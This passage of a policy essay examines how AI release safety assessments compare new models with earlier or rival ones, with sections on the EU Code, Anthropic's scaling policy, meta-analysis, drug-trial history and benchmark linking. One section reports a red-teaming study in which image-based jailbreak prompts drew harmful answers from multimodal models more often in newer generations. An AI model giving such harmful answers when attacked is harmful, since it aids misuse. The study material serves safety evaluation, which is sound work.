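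Whether the EU Code prevents drift depends on whether a similarly safe model can become the next reference, which Appendix 2 does not specify. A model released since the Code came out can be a reference only if it has completed the full assessment, which a similarly safe model may not have done. The rule about lost references supports this reading, because it requires the developer to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment, which implies that the model had not completed them before.

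A developer could argue instead that a release that used the exemption from external testing has still completed the full process. The Code requires that process before any covered model goes on the market, and the exemption is part of its rules. Under this argument, once the AI Office had received the report on that release, the release could serve as the reference for the next one, which could then serve as the reference for the one after that.

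The first reading seems to me legally stronger and more sensible, but the Code should include a sentence that settles the question. Signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It would defeat that purpose if outsiders had tested only the first model in a chain of ten. Even under the strict reading, a developer with several eligible reference models can choose the one with the highest scores.

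### When Anthropic reassesses a model

Anthropic has handled the same problem by comparing new models with earlier ones, though its choice of reference has changed. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if its "effective compute" had increased fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute expresses better performance on relevant tests as the amount of extra training computation that would have produced it. A model that didn't meet the standard needed no further testing, although the staff member responsible for the policy could order a full assessment at any time.

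Each new model was compared with the last one to receive a full assessment, rather than with the last release, so small increases added up. Suppose each release has 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before. If each were compared only with its immediate predecessor, none would reach the fourfold trigger, even after ten releases and a total increase of about 110-fold. Relative to the last fully assessed model, the second release has about 2.6 times the effective compute and the third about 4.1 times, so the third needs a full assessment. The six-month limit also applied to existing models, so it could cover an unchanged model that had become more useful because people had learned how to get more out of it.

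Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, dropped these numbers. Anthropic now publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, version 3.0 required Anthropic to publish a new analysis when it released a model that it judged "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report. Small improvements would still add up across releases until the next report, but readers could no longer calculate when the total would trigger a new analysis.

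By version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* compared new models with a wider set of earlier ones. A new public model needs an analysis if it is significantly more capable than all the models whose relevant risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, whether in a risk report, a system card or elsewhere. Suppose a risk report covers model A, and Anthropic then releases model B with a short analysis in its system card. If a third model, C, is significantly more capable than A but only slightly more capable than B, it would need an analysis under version 3.0 but not under version 3.4.

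That is reasonable if the analysis of B was thorough. If it relied mainly on B's similarity to A, a series of short comparisons could keep raising the baseline. The regular risk reports limit this, since they must assess the absolute level of remaining risk as well as changes since the last model. But Anthropic still decides what counts as significant. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also observes that the risk reports largely rely on self-reporting.

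Anthropic has also used a fixed reference. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded that model's capabilities. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the relevant threshold for automated research. It did so because ruling out the threshold had become harder and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. Comparing a model with Opus 4.5 was easier, and later releases could not weaken the comparison.

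### Successors that are easier to attack

The case for comparison would be stronger if newer models reliably kept the safety of their predecessors. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested whether they do, using two generations of four families of multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote 726 prompts meant to elicit help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half used text alone, and each of these had an equivalent that used an image. The researchers gave all eight models the same prompts. Human annotators then rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

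The results below are attack success rates, the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer.

| Older and newer model | All prompts | Prompts with images | Text-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

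The newer GPT and Claude models were easier to attack overall than their predecessors, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models were slightly harder. The Claude models still had the lowest attack success rate in each generation. Someone who tested only GPT-5 would have found a 27% success rate with images but would not have known that this was three times the rate for GPT-4o. A comparison that used only text would not have shown the increase, since GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4o on those prompts.

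This is partly because the newer GPT and Claude models refused far less often. Annotators gave refusals the lowest harm rating, so a model could score well by declining to answer. Fewer refusals may make a model both more useful to honest users and easier to misuse, but an attack success rate measures only the second effect.

The size of the changes is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The rates in the table come from the appendix and match the overall changes the paper reports, but the main text gives much lower rates for the older GPT and Claude models. For GPT-4o on text-only prompts, for example, the main text gives 4% instead of 30%, which would turn GPT-5's slight improvement into a large deterioration. Both sets of figures show the newer GPT and Claude models doing worse overall.

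Another difficulty is that seventeen people rated the first generation and twelve rated the second, so differences in how strictly they judged harm may not cancel out. The researchers' statistical model allowed for each annotator's severity, but its estimates were much less precise across generations. The standard errors were 0.06 or 0.07 for comparisons of GPT-4o with other models of its own generation, and about 0.24 for comparisons with the newer models. Ford and colleagues also report that the calculation did not fully converge, so even these figures need some caution.

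Stricter annotators alone could not explain the pattern, because they would have made all four newer models look worse. They could have exaggerated the decline in GPT and Claude and hidden some of the improvement in Pixtral and Qwen. The contrast between families is more reliable evidence. GPT's rate rose by 8 points while Pixtral's fell by 7, and a shift that affected every model equally would not change that 15-point difference.

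These were whole new generations, so the study does not show that small updates often make models less safe. It also used single prompts in American English, and the models are now well behind the frontier. But it shows why a developer should measure a model's safeguards again, even if it expects them to have carried over. The third condition in Appendix 2 concerns differences the developer knows about, so a developer that compared only capabilities could miss a change like the one in GPT-5's handling of images and still say in good faith that it knows of no relevant difference.

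### Comparison with a rival's model

A developer might instead compare its release with a model that another company already offers. Comparing the release with the developer's own earlier model is meant to show that it is about as safe as one that passed, whereas comparing it with a rival's model is usually meant to show that it adds little to an existing danger, whether or not anyone has found that danger acceptable. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for arguing that its own systems pose relatively less risk after accounting for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

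If a would-be attacker has a 10% chance of success with the best model now available, and a new model would raise it to 11%, the new model's marginal risk is 1 percentage point, while the absolute risk is 11%. Withholding the new model would prevent only the extra point. Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in version 3.0 of its policy. If one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

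The argument depends heavily on the word "unavoidably". If the rival repairs its safeguards or withdraws its model, the new model may be responsible for most of the 11%. Two companies can also each point to the other's model and treat the first 10% as the other's responsibility. Drift is also harder to stop, because neither company can keep the reference fixed. If two developers take turns releasing a model 2 points above the other's last one, ten releases again add 20 points, and only a limit on absolute risk would stop them.

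Anthropic's policy sets conditions on using marginal risk to justify a release. The company promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If it judges the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead, it must explain how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally approve the report, but if marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve it. These conditions make the reasoning easier to inspect, but they do not cap the total risk.

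The EU Code gives developers much less room to rely on a rival. A rival's model can be a safe reference only if it meets the same requirements as any other and the developer knows enough about it. The Code assumes sufficient knowledge when the developer has everything it would need to assess the model in full, including its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. A company will rarely have all this for a competitor's closed model. It might for a model whose parameters are public, if the other information is available too. California's rule blocks one form of the argument more directly, because it bars developers from discounting information that another foundation model already supplies.

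## The view that a release should be judged against all the evidence

A comparison with a reference model uses what testers know about one earlier model. Supporters of cumulative review argue that if those results bear on a release, results on its other predecessors, on rival models and from independent studies may too. They think a verdict should take account of all this evidence, though not necessarily equally. METR's estimate of research speed inside Anthropic, for example, would count in a verdict on Mythos 5.2, but for less than a measurement of Mythos 5.2 itself.

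### The principle of total evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave this idea its classic form. He wanted a logic that would measure the degree $c(h,e)$ to which evidence $e$ supports a hypothesis $h$. One hypothesis has many degrees of support, depending on which evidence is considered. The probability that a new model is dangerous might be 5% given only a clean test result, but 30% given that result and a report that the model's predecessor completed a dangerous task. Both figures can be correct, so an assessor cannot determine from the logic alone which to act on.

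Carnap (1947), in *On the application of inductive logic*, required the use of all the relevant evidence available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* describes this as the evidence available to a scientist "or her scientific community". In AI, these two bodies of evidence can differ greatly, because a developer's assessors do not have its rivals' unpublished results.

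A. J. Ayer, another philosopher, asked why anyone should prefer the figure based on more evidence if both are correct. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof from decision theory. Let $a$ be a decision, $s$ a possible state of the world, $u(a,s)$ the value of making that decision in that state, and $e$ a result the decision-maker could look at first. Then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid e)\,u(a,s)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

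The left side is the expected value of choosing after seeing the result, and the right side is the expected value of choosing without seeing it. Someone who has seen the result can still make the choice they would have made without it, so on average they cannot do worse, and they do better if some possible result would change their mind.

Suppose releasing an unsafe model does 100 units of harm, delaying a safe one does 1, and an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that a model is unsafe. The expected harm is 2 from release and 0.98 from delay, so the assessor delays. Now suppose an outside group has already run a test that raises an alarm for 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the test raised no alarm, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.2% and the assessor releases it; otherwise the assessor delays. The expected harm of this policy is about 0.30, less than a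 third of the expected harm of deciding without the result.

Good's argument has several premises:

- The evidence costs nothing. It gives no reason to hold up a decision for six months to collect another study, though it does apply to studies already on the shelf.
- The assessor interprets the evidence correctly, which means knowing how likely each result would be if the model were safe and if it were unsafe, and updating by the rules of probability.
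- The assessor then makes the best decision in light of the updated probabilities, and looking at the evidence does not itself change the options or their costs.

The conclusion is also about averages, so a particular result can still mislead.

People who want to judge each release alone can most easily attack the premise about interpretation. Suppose the outside test was useless because it would come back clean 90% of the time whether or not the model was safe. An assessor who trusted it would release the model after a clean result, even though the chance that the model was unsafe would still be 2%. The expected loss would then be about 1.9, nearly twice what it would be if the assessor had never seen the test. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether assessors can tell roughly how much an old result is worth. If they can, they should use old results, but if they usually overrate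 them, they may do better without them.

Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, defends the principle with Good's proof and discusses an apparent conflict with anti-discrimination rules, which can require an employer to disregard an applicant's sex. A developer might similarly call it unfair to hold a rival's failures against its own model. That complaint seems weaker than an applicant's, because anti-discrimination rules exist to protect the applicant, while a release verdict exists mainly to protect the public. The developer can also always answer by showing how its model differs.

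### How to pool studies

Good's proof shows why evidence is worth having but not how to add it up. The standard method in medicine is meta-analysis. If study $i$ estimates an effect of $y_i$ with standard error $s_i$, the combined estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{s_i^2+\tau^2}.$$

Its standard error is $1/\sqrt{\sum_i w_i}$. Here $s_i^2$ is the uncertainty within a study, which shrinks as the study gets larger, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects between studies, which is zero if every study measures the same effect. When $\tau^2$ is zero, a study with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. As $\tau^2$ grows, the weights become more equal, because even a very large study measures only one of many effects.

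Suppose five small uplift studies each find that people with a model's help score 0.3 points higher on some scale, with a standard error of 0.2. The 95% interval for each study runs from −0.09 to 0.69, which includes zero. Someone who read them one at a time would conclude five times that the evidence was unclear. A cumulative meta-analysis recalculates the average after each new study. With $\tau^2 = 0$, it goes like this:

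| Studies so far | Combined estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.09 to 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.02 to 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.12 to 0.48 |

The interval excludes zero after the second study. But if the true effects varied with a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval from all five studies would be −0.02 to 0.62, and the question would still be open. A central question for cumulative review is therefore how much true effects vary between AI tests.

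Recalculating after every study also raises the chance of a false alarm. If there is no effect and a reviewer checks for one at the usual 5% level after each of five equally large studies, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. After ten studies it is about 19%. *Flogging dead horses*, a study of when trials of cardiac rehabilitation had produced enough evidence, describes a remedy that Pogue and Yusuf proposed in 1997, in which the reviewer sets a stricter standard for the early checks, as trial statisticians do when they look at a trial before it ends. For dangerous capabilities, a reviewer might reasonably accept more false alarms, since missing a real danger does much more harm than a false alarm.

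### Streptokinase and aprotinin

Medicine has several well-known cases in which researchers kept running trials on a question that earlier trials had already answered. Lau and colleagues (1992), in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*, looked at 33 trials between 1959 and 1988 that tested intravenous streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, in people having heart attacks. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the combined odds ratio for death was 0.74 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.92), which means the drug lowered the odds of dying by about a quarter. Researchers then enrolled another 34,542 patients in 25 more trials, which narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate. If half of those patients were in control groups, about 17,000 people went without a drug that earlier trials had shown to work.

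Lau and colleagues had the benefit of hindsight, and doctors at the time were not convinced. Egger and Davey Smith (1995), in *Misleading meta-analysis*, note that such treatment became widely recommended only after two very large trials had confirmed the effect. The recent *Historical account of reperfusion therapy and the development of cardioprotection beyond reperfusion* credits the first of these, an Italian trial from 1986, with settling the matter. The two large trials enrolled 28,899 patients, 84% of those in the 25 supposedly unnecessary trials. Doctors had some reason to wait, because large trials have sometimes overturned the pooled results of small ones.

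Still, the evidence was already strong, and the method for pooling it already existed. Egger and Davey Smith report that the fall in deaths was highly significant by 1977, after 15 trials, so even a reviewer who set a stricter standard to allow for repeated checks would probably have been satisfied nine years before the Italian trial. Stampfer, Goldhaber and colleagues pooled the randomised trials in *Effect of intravenous streptokinase on acute myocardial infarction* (1982), four years before the Italian trial. According to the James Lind Library's summary of Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992), *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials*, patients died avoidably because textbook authors had not reviewed the trials systematically.

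Aprotinin, a drug surgeons used to reduce bleeding during heart operations, is a less straightforward case. Fergusson and colleagues reviewed its trials in 2005, and Kim and Hasford (2020) summarise the results in *Redundant trials can be prevented*. Between 1987 and 2002, 64 trials recorded whether patients needed a blood transfusion. By the twelfth, published in 1992, the combined odds ratio had settled at 0.25, so aprotinin cut the odds of needing a transfusion by three quarters. Researchers went on to publish 52 more trials. On average they cited only a fifth of the relevant earlier ones, and only 7 of 44 later reports mentioned the largest trial, which was 28 times the size of the median one.

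So far the lesson is the same as for streptokinase, but in 2006 two observational studies raised doubts about aprotinin's safety. *Pharmacological management of perioperative bleeding in cardiac surgery* reports that both linked the drug to kidney damage, and one also linked it to heart problems and strokes. Fergusson was meanwhile helping to lead a Canadian trial that compared aprotinin with two cheaper drugs in high-risk patients. CTV News reported that the trial stopped after enrolling 2,331 of a planned 3,000 patients. *A Comparison of Aprotinin and Lysine Analogues in High-Risk Cardiac Surgery* reports that 6.0% of patients on aprotinin died within 30 days, compared with 3.9% and 4.0% on the other two drugs. The relative risk of death was 1.53, with a confidence interval from 1.06 to 2.22. Aprotinin left the world market in October 2007.

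The many trials of aprotinin's effect on transfusion had told doctors very little about its effect on the risk of death. The largest trial had 1,784 patients, but the median trial had only about 64. At a death rate of 4%, a trial with 64 patients would have had one or two deaths in each group on average. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6% would have required about 1,900 patients in each group. Pooling the trials didn't help either, since several meta-analyses between 1999 and 2005 had suggested that aprotinin might lower the risk of death compared with placebo. In 2005, doctors needed no more trials of aprotinin's effect on transfusion, but they still needed trials large enough to measure its effect on deaths.

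Later evidence has not settled the safety question. Meybohm, Herrmann and colleagues (2013), in *Aprotinin May Increase Mortality in Low and Intermediate Risk*, combined randomised and observational studies of more than 30,000 patients. They found that aprotinin may increase deaths among patients at low and intermediate risk but not among those at high risk, the group that the Canadian trial had studied. Regulators in Canada and Europe have since allowed the drug back. Hébert, Fergusson and colleagues (2014), in *Regulatory decisions pertaining to aprotinin may be putting patients at risk*, objected on behalf of the Canadian trial's investigators. *Aprotinin in high-risk isolated coronary artery bypass graft patients*, one of the few studies since the drug's return, found no significant difference in deaths, but it was small. A 2025 review, *Intraoperative Hemostatic Agents in Thoracic Aortic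 Surgery*, reports that the debate continues, which shows that assessors can still disagree when they have the full record.

The aprotinin case is a warning against counting AI evaluation results without asking what they measured. A hundred virology benchmark results might settle how much models know about viruses but not whether that knowledge helps anyone make a weapon.

### Rofecoxib

Of the three cases, that of the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, is the closest to AI safety, because the question was whether a product on sale was doing harm. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after a trial found an increased risk to the heart among people who had taken it for more than 18 months. By then about 80 million people had used it.

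A large trial in 2000 found about five times as many heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib as among patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Its investigators attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, tested that explanation against the rest of the record. They combined 18 randomised trials, adding each result in the year it became available. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and people on rofecoxib had 2.30 times the risk of those in the comparison groups (95% interval 1.22 to 4.33). Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

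They then pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen. People who took it had about 14% fewer heart attacks. If rofecoxib were harmless, protection of that size would make rofecoxib users 1.16 times as likely to have a heart attack as naproxen users, far less than five times. No single trial could have ruled out the naproxen explanation so clearly. Similar reasoning could be useful for AI. If a developer blames a worrying result on a quirk of the harness or the graders, reviewers can check whether other tests with that harness or those graders show it too.

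The pooled evidence was limited, however. It rested on a few dozen heart attacks, and the increase was clearest in comparisons with naproxen. In comparisons with placebo the relative risk was 1.04, but the interval ran from 0.34 to 3.12, and the differences between comparison groups could easily have been due to chance. Ross and colleagues later addressed this weakness by analysing only placebo-controlled trials. They found 30, published and unpublished, with 20,152 participants, according to HCPLive. HealthDay reports that in December 2000 people on rofecoxib had a rate of death or clot-related events 2.18 times that of people on placebo. It puts the excess risk at 35% with data up to June 2001 and 43% by September 2004. The first estimate was too high, but it correctly indicated an increased risk nearly four years before the drug was withdrawn.

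Merck had also pooled its trials and reached a different conclusion. One of its meta-analyses found no increase in risk, and another found an increase only in comparisons with naproxen. Jüni and colleagues suggest that Merck's analysts diluted the effect by combining heart attacks with other outcomes. In their own analysis, the relative risk was 2.24 for heart attacks but 1.55 for serious cardiovascular events as a group, because rofecoxib had no visible effect on strokes. The relative risk for heart attacks also varied with outside review. It was 3.88 in trials where an outside committee reviewed the heart attacks and 0.79 in the others. A cumulative review might therefore be worth little if the developer conducts it alone and chooses the outcomes.

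All three cases became famous because pooling would have made a difference, so they cannot show how often it does. For *Accumulating Research* (2014), Clarke, Brice and Chalmers collected 50 reports containing more than 1,500 cumulative meta-analyses. Kim and Hasford counted 22 examples in which a review of existing research would have reduced uncertainty about a treatment. In four, later trials challenged a favourable early result, and in two they challenged an unfavourable one. Researchers are probably more likely to publish a cumulative meta-analysis when it shows something striking, so these figures may still overstate how often pooling makes a difference.

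### How rarely researchers look back

Medical researchers have often failed to cite earlier trials of their own question. In *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, Robinson and Goodman (2011) checked whether 1,523 trials in 227 meta-analyses cited earlier trials in the same meta-analysis. The median trial cited 21% of those it could have cited. Among trials with at least five predecessors, nearly half cited one or none. The median number cited was two, regardless of how many earlier trials there were. Robinson, quoted in Medical Xpress (2011), compared this with hearing one witness in a criminal trial and ignoring twelve others. The comparison may be a little unfair, since researchers could have considered earlier trials when planning their own without citing them. Robinson and Goodman acknowledge that they could not tell whether this had happened.

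Medical editors have tried to change this. Since 1996 the CONSORT statement, a set of reporting standards for trials, has asked researchers to interpret their findings in light of all the available evidence. In July 2005 *The Lancet* began to require researchers reporting clinical trials to summarise previous findings and explain how their own trial changed that summary, according to *Putting research into context* (2010), a *Lancet* editorial reposted by Ovarian Cancer and Us. PharmaTimes' *Systematic reviews thin on the ground in trial reports* (2010) reports that the journal extended the request to all research reports submitted after 1 August 2010. Researchers could either carry out an up-to-date systematic review or cite a recent one by somebody else. The instructions, reproduced in Testing Treatments' *Instructions to authors to put research in context*, require them to say how they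 searched for earlier evidence, how they judged its quality and what their study adds to it.

It is unclear whether such rules work. PharmaTimes describes an audit of five leading medical journals in which only one of 28 trial reports placed its result in an updated systematic review. The same researchers repeated the audit in May 2022 and found one of 34. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews* (Jia and colleagues, 2023) found improvement on a weaker standard. The share of trials that cited any earlier review rose from 36% before 2008 to 72% from 2020. But trials in journals that required such citations were no more likely to include them, so the improvement may have had another cause, perhaps the growing number of reviews available to cite.

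Kim and Hasford would apply the requirement before a trial begins. They want ethics committees and drug regulators to approve a trial only if the applicants show that it addresses a real remaining uncertainty and that earlier research shaped its design. That would be harder to ignore than a journal's instructions, because a committee can refuse permission. But the main complaint in medicine is about wasted trials, and a similar rule for AI could do harm if a developer used it to argue that old results made new tests unnecessary. An assessor can consider the whole record and still require a full set of tests on every release.

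### How far the comparison with drugs holds

One objection to the medical examples is that a drug stays the same between trials, while a line of AI models changes between releases. Patients in 1988 received essentially the same streptokinase as patients in 1973, but Mythos 5.2 differs from Mythos 5 because its developer changed it on purpose. Safeguards can also get worse from one generation to the next, as Ford and colleagues found when they attacked GPT-5 with images. If the true effect shifts with each release, an average over many releases may not describe any of them.

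Surgery may be a better comparison. *Evidence of surgical outcomes fluctuates over time*, a cumulative meta-analysis of keyhole and open operations for appendicitis, points out that surgical equipment and techniques improve and that surgeons learn from practice. The same operation may therefore be done differently in a later trial than in an earlier one, and evidence about its effectiveness can change. Surgical researchers still pool their trials, but they also have to check whether the effect changes over time.

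Drug trials are also less uniform than the objection suggests. The rofecoxib trials used doses from 12.5 to 50 milligrams, lasted from four weeks to more than a year, and included patients with two kinds of arthritis and patients with back pain. Jüni and colleagues checked whether the risk differed with dose or duration and found little sign that it did. They had to examine the results to learn that they were consistent enough to pool.

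Supporters of cumulative review can also reply that much else, including the question, stays the same when the model changes. For each new release, assessors want to know whether a novice with the model's help gets further with dangerous biology than a novice without it. Earlier answers show how large such effects have been and which kinds of task produced them, though they do not settle the question for the new model.

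Test methods also persist from one release to the next. A developer that uses the same virology questions on ten models learns about the questions as well as the models. It may find that scores fail to predict what experts think of a model's help, or that recent models score so highly that the questions no longer distinguish between them. Results from a single release cannot show either problem. In this respect, the test may be the proper counterpart of the drug in a drug trial, because it stays roughly the same from trial to trial.

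The threat of biological weapons changes more slowly than AI models do. Making such a weapon requires someone to acquire materials, work skillfully in a laboratory and do a lot of troubleshooting. A new release changes how much help someone can get with these steps, but not the steps themselves. A study that identified the step at which novices usually fail would remain useful for several generations of models. It would eventually go out of date, for instance if companies that sell DNA changed how they screen customers.

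None of this means that an old score should count as much as a new one. An assessor can discount it instead. Suppose an earlier model's result $y_0$ has a standard error of $s_0$, and ability usually rises by $g$ points per release with a standard deviation of $d$. The old result then predicts a score of $y_0+g$ for the new model, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{s_0^2+d^2}.$$

Suppose the old and new models' tests each have a standard error of 3 points, and ability usually rises by 5 points between releases, give or take 4. A prediction of the new model's ability from the old model's result then has a standard error of 5 points. Combining that prediction with the new test lowers the standard error from 3 points to about 2.6, roughly the same improvement as adding a third more questions to the new test. If the rise varies by 12 points instead of 4, the old result is worth only about 6% more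 questions, and ignoring it would hardly matter.

The old result matters much more when new evidence is scarce. If a developer can run only a small uplift study of the new model, with a standard error of 10 points, the prediction from the old result, with a standard error of 5, deserves four times as much weight as the study. If the developer skips the study, as Anthropic may for a model that does not advance the frontier, assessors have only the prediction. To calculate these weights, assessors need to know how much ability varies from one release to the next. They can estimate that only from earlier releases, so they have to look at old results even if they end up giving them almost no weight.

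## Whether results from different models, testers and years can be combined

An old result can help predict a new one only if the two scores are on the same scale. Testers choose different questions, tools and scoring rules, and any of these can change a score as much as a new model does. The case for cumulative review therefore depends on how much of the record already shares a scale and how much of the rest could be converted to one.

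### What the public record looks like

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, a large part of the public record. The results covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice to work out what a reader needs to know about a result, then built software that collects results from leaderboards, testing tools and contributors, matches entries that refer to the same model and test, and notes which details are missing.

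Inconsistent names for models and tests make results harder to combine. One model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". A reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, is actually for a subset called MATH-500, so it isn't directly comparable with another model's score on the full set.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of entries (each one model's result on one benchmark by one measure) lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Nearly 94% omitted the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, and almost 96% omitted the maximum length of an answer. For agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task through a series of actions, no entry included the plan of the evaluation or its limits. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the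 basic details on average and developers supplied none. Leaderboards may have left out some of these details when they copied the scores, but a reviewer would still have to find them elsewhere.

Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, so nobody could compare them with a second tester's. Several organisations had reported results for the same model on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%.

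That last figure comes from a small and unrepresentative part of the collection. Among all the pairs with more than one reporter, only 7.2% showed such a difference. This percentage is probably so much lower because many testers who reported the same pair used different measures, so their results couldn't be compared. The 5% cut-off also doesn't account for chance. And the collection consists of public benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about the specialised biology and cybersecurity tests in system cards, which outsiders can rarely repeat.

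### How much the method moves a score

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve completely. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The 37-point difference came entirely from the harness, which is the software around the model.

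The right score depends on the reviewer's question. The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing models from different developers. But an assessor who wants to know what a capable user could get out of Astra needs the higher score, because that user can also build a better harness. Comparing the higher score with an older model's score on the standard harness would answer neither question, because part of the difference would come from the harness rather than the model.

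The analysis can change a result even when the model and its answers stay the same. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR corrected its calculations in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Its January table had given Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, which a 20% cut would lower to 256.

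METR's January figures also implied that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, a 20% cut removes about 29 days of progress. This hardly matters to someone asking whether horizons are growing, but it could reverse a comparison between two models released a month apart if only one of their figures includes the correction. Recalculating every model's score in the same way requires the raw results, so a reviewer who has only the scores from a published table can't do it.

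Even the way a tester reaches a model can change its score. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two benchmarks of bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant through both the ChatGPT web page and the API, the interface that programmers use, with web search on and off. They asked each question three times in each condition, which gave 4,812 answers. With search off, the web page was 2 or 3 points less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 points and, on one benchmark, made the web page more accurate than the API. Most benchmark results come from the API, without any check of the product that the public uses.

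The repeated questions help assess the role of chance in the audit. Encarnación and colleagues got inconsistent answers across the three runs on up to 21% of questions. At that rate, two runs of a 200-question test would differ by more than 5 points only about 5% to 10% of the time. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain why half of the comparable results in Reuel and colleagues' collection diverged, unless most of those tests were very short. Differences in method are a more likely cause, but so few of the settings are on record that a reviewer usually cannot tell which differences were responsible.

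### Linking one test to another

Developers retire tests that have become too easy, so a review covering several years has to compare models that never took the same one. Exam designers have a similar problem when they want this year's marks to mean the same as last year's. They solve it with item response theory, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

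$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}.$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The same formula can be applied to whole tests if each test has a single difficulty.

Suppose model A scores 80% on an old test and model B scores 80% on a new one. Comparing the models requires knowing how much harder one test is than the other. If a third model, C, scored 50% on the old test and 20% on the new one, the formula implies that the new test is about 1.4 units harder. A's ability is about 1.4 units above the old test's difficulty, and B's is about 1.4 units above the new test's, so B is about 1.4 units more able than A. The formula also predicts the score each model would have got on the other test.

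| Model | Old test | New test | Ability relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| A | 80% | 50% (predicted) | 1.4 |
| B | 94% (predicted) | 80% | 2.8 |

The link adds uncertainty. If each test has 100 independent questions, the 95% interval for B's lead over A runs from about 0.5 to 2.3 units. If both models had taken the new test and got the scores in the table, the interval would run from about 0.8 to 2.0 units.

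A systematic error in C's scores would distort the comparison more. Suppose a poor harness lowered C's score on the new test, and C would have scored 35% with a better one. The new test is then only 0.6 units harder than the old one, and B's lead over A also shrinks to 0.6. The same error would affect every other comparison that relied on C. Using ten linking models instead of one would average out such errors, but not if all ten were run on the new test with the same poor harness.

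The simple formula also assumes that every test separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. A common extension gives each test or question a second number, its discrimination $a$:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}.$$

If the new test has a discrimination of 2 and the old one has 1, the same four scores from the same three models lead to a different result. C is 0.7 units below the new test's difficulty and B is 0.7 units above it, which makes B as able as A. With only one linking model, testers cannot tell which version of the formula is right. They need several, spread over a range of abilities, to see how steeply scores rise on each test.

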